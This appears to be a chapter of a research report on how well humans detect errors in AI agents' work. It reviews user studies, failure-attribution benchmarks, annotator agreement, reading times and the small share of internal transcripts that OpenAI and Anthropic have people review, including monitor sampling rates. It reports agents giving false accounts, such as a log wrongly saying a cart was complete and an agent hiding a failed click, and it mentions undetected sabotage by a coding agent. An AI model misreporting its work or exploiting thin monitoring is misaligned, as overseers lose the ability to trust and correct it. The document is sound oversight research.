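In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave people the output of AI models and agents, some of it wrong, and recorded which errors they noticed. Most of the experiments are small, but they bear more directly on the question than studies of people checking code or X-rays. Participants knew that their job was to check, and errors were common. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so they should catch a smaller share in an office whose agent is usually right.

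### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

Twelve employees tried Magentic-UI in the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft Research. Each participant gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in while it worked. Among runs that didn't break down or run out of time, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

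Three people noticed that the agent had estimated the youth price, but none of them went on to find the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one after a prompt from the agent and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

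In the second study, twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first, looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was right. The researchers had summarized each run by hand as either a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written justification with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the answer's requirements along with the agent's assumptions. The full transcript was always available next to the summary.

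| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Justification with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The checklist did best, but each summary had its own tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to find. Participants also spent the most time with the checklist and turned to the full transcript eight times while using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the justification. Some of the extra catches may have come from more reading. With so few judgments, chance could also explain much of the difference.

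### A better display and the same number of catches

In the third, better-controlled study, twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, half of them wrong. They saw four runs as plain transcripts, with the agent's text and screenshots, and four in a new display that added a checklist, highlights and links between the two. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the plain transcript and 77% with the new display.

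The new display doesn't seem to have helped people catch errors at all. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't give a detection rate, but one can derive it from their table of results. There were 48 judgments per display, 24 of them about right answers and 24 about wrong ones, so 73% is 35 correct judgments and 77% is 37. With the new display, nobody rejected a right answer. With the plain transcript, the confidence ratings of people who did so had a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two people who answered 1 and 2. Subtracting the right answers that people accepted leaves the wrong answers they caught:

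plain transcript: 35 − 22 = 13

new display: 37 − 24 = 13

The average confidence calculated from these counts also matches the table's figure for each display. Participants therefore caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, and the gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

People who missed an error were more confident with the new display. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence 4.82 on average, compared with 3.64 with the plain transcript. This side effect would be worrying if real, but the result is based on 11 misses per display, and the confidence interval for the difference only just excludes zero. People who caught an error did so slightly faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but that difference could be due to chance.

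Even the 54% partly reflects work other than reading. Participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, as in the *HANSEL* study. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. In the chair example, this kind of check would confirm that 400 times €84 is €33,600.

### Logs that misstate what happened

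The agent's log of the shopping cart was clear but false, and one participant believed it. Only the browser showed that an item was missing.

Summaries built from a transcript repeat such mistakes. When a transcript contained a false statement that the agent had met a requirement, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately marked the requirement as met in their checklists, as software that wrote checklists from transcripts would probably do. The new display showed the false statement with a green check mark. One participant was uneasy about the check marks because they made the system look completely confident about everything.

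Clearer writing can't correct a false record, and it may make the record more convincing. To catch the error, a reader needs material the agent didn't write, such as the screenshot of the cart or the raw text of a supplier's page. If the transcript leaves this material out to save space, even a careful reader can't find the error.

### A coding agent with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a larger experiment, in which 36 people each worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the automatic checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, its code passed the checks but had a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

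One silent defect was in a program for gym bills, which ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it. Another was in a program for merging overlapping classes, which also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of 12 people fixed it. Across all six defects, participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no noticeable difference.

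The researchers followed each of the 71 cases to see where it went wrong.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the defect, but they didn't realize it | 5 |
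| The participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants noticed 32 of 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 of them. In about half of the cases, the participant never had any evidence of the defect to look at. When participants produced such evidence with a targeted test, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases. Hetzel's testers did worse, noticing only about half of the failures in their own output. The main difficulty was knowing what to check, which supports the earlier suggestion to give readers a specific job.

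Participants were usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for the others. Readers who asked for help only when they felt unsure would therefore miss most of these errors. Basili and Selby's programmers had a better idea of how many bugs they had missed, perhaps because they knew that every program had several.

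People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen people each fixed one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher out of 5 when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. A manager could learn something when a reader reports checking less carefully than usual, although the researchers learned little from comparing one person's rating with another's.

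People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes making the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that people would have caught more defects by spending more time. As with the slow code reviews, finding a problem is itself a reason to take longer.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, seeing the agent fail may have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people. The two counts add up to 13 of 35, but the paper elsewhere gives 40% for all silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. If the missing fix belongs to the group of 11, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

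Participants improved more clearly after the first round, when they saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. In the second round they chose better tests and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. Still, an office can provide such feedback, for example by showing readers the planted errors they missed.

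These participants could run the program they were checking. Someone with only a transcript has fewer ways to test a suspicion, so 39% may be too high for reading alone. The agent also did not try to hide anything, and deliberate concealment should make errors harder to find. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 100 developers, most of whom missed deliberate sabotage by a coding agent.

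Long and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 16 developers used a dashboard and activity logs to supervise several coding agents at once. The developers finished tasks at a 63% higher rate than without the tool, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Developers can't judge whether code is right just by knowing which agents are busy or stuck.

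### Catching errors with and without a transcript

Every participant in the studies above could see a record of what the agent did or the full code it produced, so these studies can't show how much the transcript helped. Two other experiments compared people who had a transcript with people who didn't, but neither asked them to find the error in an agent's run.

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep a library of skills, which are reusable instructions and pieces of code. These agents rewrite their skills as they learn, and a change that helps with a new task can make the agent fail at an old one. Eighteen software engineering students each judged whether 60 proposed edits would preserve the old behavior, making 1,080 judgments in total. Half of the edits were harmful. The students saw the edit alone, with three raw transcripts, or with a set of automatically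 generated tests.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful edits caught | Sound edits accepted | Overall accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit alone | 57% | 52% | 55% | 95 seconds |
| Edit and three raw transcripts | 68% | 66% | 67% | 83 seconds |
| Edit and generated tests | 85% | 84% | 85% | 61 seconds |

The 67% was calculated by averaging the two rates before it. Transcripts therefore increased the share of harmful edits caught by about 11 percentage points and reduced false alarms.

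Yi and colleagues write in their appendix that reviewers who saw only the edit wrongly accepted 18% of harmful edits, but this is inconsistent with a catch rate of 57%, which means they accepted 43%. The catch rates are probably correct, because averaging them with the acceptance rates for sound edits gives the overall accuracy reported in the main text.

The 11-point gain measures how much transcripts help people predict the effect of an edit to a skill, which is a different task from finding mistakes in the run a transcript records. The gain also starts from near chance, since reviewers who saw only the edit were 55% accurate and guessing would give 50%. But reviewers spent only 83 seconds on an edit and three transcripts, so they can hardly have read much of the transcripts, and more careful readers might have gained more.

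The larger gain from generated tests is weak evidence of how well people catch errors by reading, because reviewers saw each test's result as well as the test itself. In the audit that supplied the students' items, an automatic system built on the same tests caught 89% of harmful edits and wrongly rejected 8% of sound ones. Someone who followed its decisions would have been right about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the reviewers.

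The second comparison found no gain in error detection from showing people the model's reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people an AI model's answers to eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but generally couldn't solve the problems. They earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another 25 also saw the model's full reasoning.

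People who saw only the answers accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones, and people who also saw the reasoning accepted 54.0%. Seeing the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%. It made people more accurate overall, but only because they accepted more of the right answers. It didn't measurably help them catch errors, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a real effect of up to 14 points in either direction could have gone undetected.

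The measured gain from transcripts thus ranges from nothing to about 11 points, on tasks that only resemble checking an agent's work. A plausible explanation for the difference between the two results is that a skill's old transcripts contain facts that the edit doesn't, while the reasoning behind an exam answer contains little that a reader could check without knowing the subject. An agent's transcript may contain both new facts and reasoning that is hard to check. In the chair example, the supplier's price list is a new fact for the reader, while the agent's explanation of why it chose €84 is only an argument.

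### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second Microsoft study, one participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another said they could have followed a similar process themselves.

An agent can follow a good plan and still get a wrong answer. In the chair example, the agents open the supplier's page, note the price, multiply it by 400 and compare the totals. Those are the right steps, and a run that noted €96 would have followed the same ones, so a reader can't tell the two runs apart by looking at the plan. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which showed the steps most prominently.

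If an agent's steps look sensible in most runs, whether the answer is right or wrong, then sensible steps are only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all answers are right, and that the steps look sensible in 95% of runs with a right answer and 80% of runs with a wrong one. Among the runs that look sensible, the share with a right answer is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, so seeing sensible steps should raise a reader's confidence in the answer only from 50% to 54%.

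A process that looks wrong is stronger evidence than one that looks right. In the same example, 5% of runs with right answers have strange steps, compared with 20% of runs with wrong answers, so a run with strange steps has an 80% chance of being wrong. Several participants found errors this way. One noticed that the agent had never read the reviews closely enough to see whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. Reading the process is worthwhile for finding faults, but finding none is weak evidence that the answer is right.

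Palod and colleagues saw something similar with exam problems, where people's feeling that they understood the AI's reasoning was a poor sign that its answer could be trusted. When people said the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and their judgments were right 56% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they judged only 36% correct, and their judgments were right 67% of the time.

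Reading an AI's reasoning can even lead people to set aside something they know. In an experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and about 81.5% when they did. Longer explanations were no more persuasive than short ones.

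The tone of the text may also affect how many errors people catch. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one short piece of AI reasoning about whether the situation in a picture was morally acceptable. They were less likely to notice an error when the text used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". An effect of this size would reduce a 60% chance of noticing an error to about 48%.

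People who agreed with the AI's verdict in that experiment were also less likely to report an error in its reasoning. Park and colleagues interpret this to mean that people check the reasoning less carefully when they agree with the verdict. But they asked about errors before they asked about agreement, so spotting an error may instead have led people to disagree.

Giving readers a case against the answer might help them reject wrong answers. Palod and colleagues showed another group a generated explanation that argued both for and against each answer. This group accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw only the answer, and accepted more of the right answers. The difference could be due to chance, but the idea is easy to try on agents' transcripts.

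### Short reasoning with planted errors

People can be very good at finding errors when the text is short and they can check every step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them solutions of about four steps, some with one planted error. People picked out the wrong step 95.5% of the time when the solution was a plain series of steps, 57% when the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, and 52% when it first set out a general template.

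This is the strongest evidence here that the form of a text affects how many errors people find in it. Perhaps the plan and the template gave readers more sensible-looking text to get through before they reached the mistake. But each format had only around 20 readings of a flawed solution, and each person saw the same problem in all six formats tested. They probably knew the right answer by the later formats, so the 95.5% figure is probably higher than it would be on a first reading.

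Readers weren't good judges of which format helped them. More people preferred the format with a plan (26%) than the plain steps (22%). They most often chose the format that split the problem into smaller questions as best for locating errors, but it had the highest rate of false alarms, 21% compared with 8% for plain steps. Those rates seem to represent about five false alarms and two, so the difference may be due to chance.

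In *ReTrace* (2025), people who read a model's raw reasoning judged its answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases. The questions were easy and the answers simple to verify, so almost any presentation would have worked.

Errors were harder to find in the short texts that Park and colleagues used, because a moral judgment can't be checked the way arithmetic can. Of the texts with planted errors, readers reported an error in 69% of those that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those with a missing step. The 39% overstates how well people noticed omissions, because 15.5% of readers reported an error in texts that had none. Code reviewers also had difficulty noticing omissions.

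### Small samples, short tasks and low stakes

The detection rates in these experiments are hard to compare without also considering false alarms. The table omits the second Microsoft study, which used different tasks for each display.

| Experiment | What people checked | Errors caught | Sound work reported as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, plain transcript | A web agent's answers | 54% | 8% |
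| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | A web agent's answers | 54% | 0% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | A coding agent's programs | 45% noticed, 39% fixed | Not measured |
| Yi and colleagues, with raw transcripts | Edits to an agent's skills | 68% | 34% |
| Palod and colleagues, with reasoning | Answers to exam problems | 46% | 25% |
| Park and colleagues | Short moral reasoning | 39–69% | 16% |
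| Lim and colleagues | Reasoning of about four steps | 52–96% | 8–21% |

The students who judged edits caught more errors than the people who checked the web agent, but they also raised about four times as many false alarms. Measured by d′, the web agent's readers were better at telling errors from correct work. They scored about 1.5 with the plain transcript, compared with about 0.9 for the students and 0.6 for the exam readers. The earlier example of a reader with a d′ of 2 was therefore optimistic, and readers with a lower d′ have a harder time when errors are rare.

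A reasonable but very uncertain estimate is that an attentive person catches about half of the errors when checking one fairly short run with some way to verify the answer. If every judgment were independent, 13 catches out of 24 would be compatible with a true rate of 35% to 72%, and 28 out of 71 with 29% to 51%. The real ranges are wider because the same people and tasks appear several times. In the coding experiment, the choice of defects alone could have changed the result substantially, since success ranged from 8% to 75% across defects.

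The experiment by Park and colleagues is by far the largest of these, and its rates are more precise. But each of its 800 participants judged one short text, which is very different from following an agent through dozens of steps. A trial of that size that gave some participants complete agent transcripts and others only the final output would give a much better estimate of how many more errors people catch with transcripts.

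The short time limits probably reduced detection somewhat. Participants in the third Microsoft study had about five minutes per answer, and a timer turned red when they ran over. In ordinary work, though, many people would spend less than five minutes. Several participants said they wouldn't put this much effort into everyday tasks, and one said that when using such systems they "can shut [their] brain off".

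The low stakes of these experiments also matter. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. A person about to spend €38,400 on chairs has more reason to open the supplier's page than a volunteer in a laboratory. But that person may also have ten other agents waiting, and has not been told that some of the answers are wrong.

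## Experts labelling failed agent runs

The volunteers who checked the web agent's answers had about five minutes for each and didn't know which ones were wrong. Experts who label failed runs for benchmarks have much better conditions. These benchmarks test whether a model can find the mistake in a failed run, so researchers need transcripts in which people have already found it. The experts have technical training, know that the run failed, follow written guidelines, and can take their time. Some also have the correct answer. An office worker who checks agents between other tasks is unlikely to do better than these experts.

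Experts labelling a failed run know that it contains an error and have to locate it, which is a different task from noticing that something went wrong. But the dataset builders publish how long the experts spent reading and how often they disagreed, and both figures are hard to find elsewhere.

### Two benchmarks and two rules for blame

For a benchmark called Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems equally among three experts on AI agents. For each run, the expert named the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, gave a reason, and marked the answer as certain or uncertain. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's answers, and they discussed any that looked wrong.

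The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own answers. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average initial disagreement of about 20%. That figure comes from experts voting on each other's uncertain cases, so it doesn't measure how often two experts would choose the same step if both read every transcript independently.

The labelling took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per run. For one set of tasks, Zhang, Yin and colleagues kept only 30 runs of the web-browsing system Magentic-One, because its long transcripts were too complex to label. A more representative sample would have raised the average.

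A later benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs. Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems labeled them in much the same way. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't report how many hours this took or what share of answers were uncertain, but it does report how well the first answers agreed before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for the choice of agent and 0.64 for the choice of step. Two people seldom pick the same step by chance, so 0.64 probably means that two labelers chose the same one about two thirds of the time.

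The two benchmarks have different rules for blame, so two experts can both understand a transcript perfectly and still blame different agents. In the chair example, an expert following Who&When's rule would blame the research agent, whose wrong note came first. TraceElephant's rule is to find the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If the office had told the comparison agent to verify every price, failure would have become inevitable only when that agent skipped the check, and an expert following this rule would blame the comparison agent.

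### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in a run rather than locating the decisive one. Six experts read about 150 transcripts, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 types of failure, such as ignoring another agent's input or stopping too early.

Three of the experts then used a draft of the list to label five transcripts separately. Their agreement was very weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rewrote, split and merged the definitions until they agreed on those five. Kappa was then 0.92 on five new transcripts and 0.84 on another five.

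The experts can't have become much better readers between rounds, so most of their early disagreement was probably about what counts as a problem. Five transcripts is a very small sample, and Cemri and colleagues counted two experts as agreeing if both saw a type of failure anywhere in the transcript, even at different steps. Still, the jump from 0.24 suggests that an office should agree on definitions before it compares its reviewers, because a reviewer who seems to miss errors may just define them differently.

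Written definitions don't prevent every labelling problem. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with debugging experience label 841 errors in 148 transcripts, and reported high agreement. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) re-examined these labels and found overlapping categories, such as "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance". In some cases, the annotator's written reason contradicted the text they had marked.

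### How two readers can both be right

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the agreed answer doubtful in 14, some of them for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, the fault was in how two agents worked together. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the step the experts had chosen.

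In one of the 14 runs, careful readers could blame different steps. An agent called the Orchestrator told another, the WebSurfer, which operated a browser, to click on a control that didn't exist. The WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated and didn't report the problem. One reader could blame the Orchestrator for giving an impossible instruction, and another could blame the WebSurfer for hiding the problem. The system also made four attempts in that run, first by scrolling and then by using a calendar, so a third reader could point to a different attempt.

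The definition of a decisive error also makes labelling harder, because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, which a reader can only imagine. Ma and colleagues tested this by having a model suggest the faulty step, editing the instructions or plan at that point, and rerunning the system from there. This turned 18% of the failed runs into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Depending on the tasks, the reruns confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the suggestions, so even a rerun often doesn't establish whether the suggested step was the decisive error.

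For MP-Bench, the benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three specialists with at least five years of AI work each read every failed run. They judged every step separately, wrote down what the agent should have done instead, and didn't have to reach a consensus. Of the steps that at least one specialist blamed for the failure, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%.

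Some of those lone judgments are differences of opinion about strategy. For example, one specialist may expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. But the percentages don't show how many are differences of opinion and how many are oversights, where a reader would have agreed if someone had pointed the step out.

### Longer runs and higher scores

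*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the longest transcripts, averaging 156 steps, and the lowest agreement on which step to blame. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the failed runs. They knew the outcome and had model-written summaries to help them navigate the transcripts. When two students read the same run, they blamed the same agent or role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart.

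One of those runs resembles the chair example. An agent planning a trip mistook the price of a room for one night for the price for two. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget but not the room price. Half of the errors in this benchmark occurred 48 or more steps before the end, so a reader who works backward from the bad result often has to go through dozens of steps to reach the error.

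Some other studies report much better agreement, but their readers had more help. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for the critical step in coding runs. The readers were the paper's own authors, who had the correct solution, could run the code, and read every run of the tasks assigned to them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, also for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted the labels, and two people checked the draft against the whole transcript. If both accepted the same mistake in the draft, they would have counted as agreeing.

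People agree more easily on whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged runs of agents that operate a computer, using a list of requirements for each task. Depending on the agent, two students gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs. The top figure is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa is:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

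For that agent, actual agreement was 98.6% and kappa was 0.86, so the agreement expected by chance must have been about 90%, which happens when nearly all runs have the same outcome. A kappa of 0.86 is still high, and it suggests that an office could get consistent verdicts by writing down what a finished task must include, though somebody would have to do this for every kind of task.

### About half an hour per transcript

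Reading times are fairly similar across these studies. For MP-Bench, each specialist took an average of 14 minutes on a shorter run (about 8 steps) and 31 minutes on a longer one (about 33 steps). In Deshpande and colleagues' study, reading took 30 minutes for a web research transcript and 40 for a coding transcript. Including verification, the totals were about 110 and 120 minutes, respectively. In *Counsel* (2026), people who had a model's list of suspected errors on the screen took about 20 minutes for a customer service transcript and 30 for one in which an agent wrote code to analyze data.

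*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports the reading pace closest to that of an ordinary job. Evaluators read conversations between customers and a voice agent alongside a correct version of each, and finished 10 to 15 in a six-hour working day, or one every 24 to 36 minutes. Even at that pace, three evaluators disagreed about how many turns the agent took to recover from misheard speech in one group of telecom conversations, with average counts of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

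| What people read | Minutes per transcript | Help they had | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and research tasks, about 8 steps | 14 | Knew the run had failed | *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* |
| Web and research tasks, about 33 steps | 31 | Knew the run had failed | *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* |
| Web research | 30 | List of error types | Deshpande and colleagues |
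| Coding | 40 | List of error types | Deshpande and colleagues |
| Customer service | 20 | A model's suspected errors | *Counsel* |
| Data analysis | 30 | A model's suspected errors | *Counsel* |
| Voice conversations | 24–36 | Correct version alongside | Singh and colleagues |

These times include writing labels and reasons, so someone who only had to accept or reject a run would be faster. But many agents now produce much longer transcripts. The two MP-Bench averages are consistent with about 9 minutes to understand the task plus 41 seconds per step. At that rate, a 156-step run would take nearly two hours. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two averages and researchers count steps differently, but half an hour is probably too little for a run that long.

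Readers of very long transcripts must already be skipping a lot. The final version of Cemri and colleagues' paper reports that their experts each spent over 20 hours labeling, and that settling disagreements took about 10 more. If all six together spent 120 hours on 150 transcripts, each transcript got 48 minutes. Covering 15,000 lines in that time would mean reading over 300 lines a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check them, even with so much repetition to skip. Most advice on reviewing code allows a few hundred lines an hour.

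Some researchers no longer rely on unaided reading. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is very roughly 49,000 words. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, one run would take over three hours to read. The researchers called unaided reading prohibitively slow and had Claude Opus 4.6 propose the passages most likely to contain the error. People then checked each proposal against the transcript and could move or reject it.

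### Errors that the record leaves out

The Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote but omit some of what it received, such as its instructions and the messages the software passed to it. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, a developer can't reliably identify the cause of the failure from such a record.

Suppose the research agent in the chair example had correctly noted "€96, or €84 for orders above 500", but the software had shortened this to "€84" before passing it to the comparison agent. If the transcript recorded only outputs, a reader would see a correct note followed by a comparison using the wrong price, and would naturally blame the comparison agent. With the inputs included, the reader could see that the comparison agent had received only "€84".

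TraceElephant includes these inputs, along with details of how the system was set up. When Chen and colleagues removed both, an AI system found the right step in 17% of runs instead of 30%, and the right agent in 54% instead of 66%. The difference in finding the right step is 13 percentage points, which they describe as a 76% relative improvement from fuller records. Nobody has repeated the comparison with human readers. People might gain less, since fuller records take longer to read.

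Chen and colleagues' 21% estimate implies that the record doesn't reliably show the cause of failure in about 39 of the 184 runs in Who&When. Its three experts still reached agreement on all 184. They could visit the websites the agents used, which may have settled some of these cases. In the others, they may have agreed on a plausible guess.

A complete record of inputs and outputs can still leave out the reason for a decision. The research agent may have written down €84 because it was the last price on the page, and then explained that it chose the "best available rate". Annotators can't measure how often this happens by labeling transcripts, because they can't count reasons that aren't in the text. To measure it, researchers have to change something the model sees, such as the order of the prices, and, if the answer changes, check whether the written reasoning mentions the cause.

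### What agreement shows about detection

Agreement rates don't measure how many errors readers catch, because two readers can agree when both have missed the same error, and readers could disagree about the Orchestrator's instruction without either being wrong. Most of these readers saw only failed runs, so they couldn't mistake a successful run for a failed one or pass a failed one as successful. They also didn't see runs that reached the right answer despite a mistake on the way. *Annotrace* (2026) uses such a run to argue for labeling individual steps as well as outcomes.

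Agreement does limit how accurate readers can be, if each run has one right answer. Whenever two readers choose different steps, at most one of them is right. If they agree in a share p of the runs, the best possible case is that both are right every time they agree and one is right every time they don't:

average accuracy ≤ p + (1 − p) ÷ 2 = (1 + p) ÷ 2

For the students in *LongRCA Bench*, p was 0.403, so on average they located the right step in at most 70% of runs. If they were equally good and worked independently, the upper limit falls to 63%, the square root of p. There is no lower limit, because they could have agreed on wrong answers. If a run can have several right answers, as MP-Bench assumes, the upper limits don't hold either.

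In MP-Bench, all three specialists blamed 16.2% of the steps that anyone blamed, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. For every 100 blamed steps, they therefore made (16.2 × 3) + (27.8 × 2) + 56.1 = 160 judgments of blame, or about 53 each. If all 100 steps were real errors, the average specialist found at most 53% of them, and less if all three missed others. If only the 44 steps blamed by two or more specialists were real errors, the average specialist found 79% of them, but about a third of the specialists' judgments were false alarms. The 79% is also too high, because it leaves out any real errors that only one specialist noticed.

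These figures are shares of steps. Reviewers could catch a larger share of bad runs, because noticing one bad step is enough to know that a run needs attention. But the specialists knew beforehand that every run had failed, and they spent up to half an hour looking for the reason.

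## How many transcripts people read in practice

In the experiments and benchmarks, researchers gave people transcripts to read, but at work somebody has to decide that a transcript is worth opening. Figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic show that people formally review almost none of the transcripts from agents working inside those companies.

### About fifty a week at each company

In March 2026 OpenAI described an AI monitor that checks the transcripts of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and that OpenAI passed about 1,000 of them to its safety and security staff. Many of those came from internal tests in which staff tried to provoke bad behavior. No real conversation reached the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming.

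*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, puts the share that OpenAI escalated at 0.001% to 0.01%. The range is wide because "tens of millions" could mean 10 million or nearly 100 million. People reviewed a smaller share of ordinary work, since that share excludes the tests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its own measurements on September 17, 2026, as Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and that is one or two out of every thousand. Anthropic's agents must therefore produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them:

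50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005%

The number of flags comes from the September measurements, and the number read comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, so the two numbers may not cover exactly the same agents.

OpenAI's 1,000 runs in five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's number. The percentages differ so much because Anthropic counts far more transcripts. If each transcript takes half an hour to read, as it did for the experts who labeled failed runs, reading 50 takes 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 1,250 people working 40 hours a week.

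Most of Anthropic's transcripts are probably short. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. That is about 5 million hours of agent work a week, or an average of three to six minutes per transcript if the transcript count covers the same agents. If people mostly read long runs, they cover a larger share of the work than of the transcripts, but even fifty ten-hour runs would be only 0.01% of the agents' hours that week.

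### Transcripts the monitors skip

At Anthropic, the 50 transcripts come from runs that a monitor has already checked, and the monitors skip many runs. The sampling rates below are from the August Risk Report, as summarized in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent software | The model's output only | 100% |
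| Other reasoning that involves tools | The model's output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a large effect, from common coding agents | The output and what came before it | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | The output and what came before it | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The output and what came before it | 0.02%, inconsistently |

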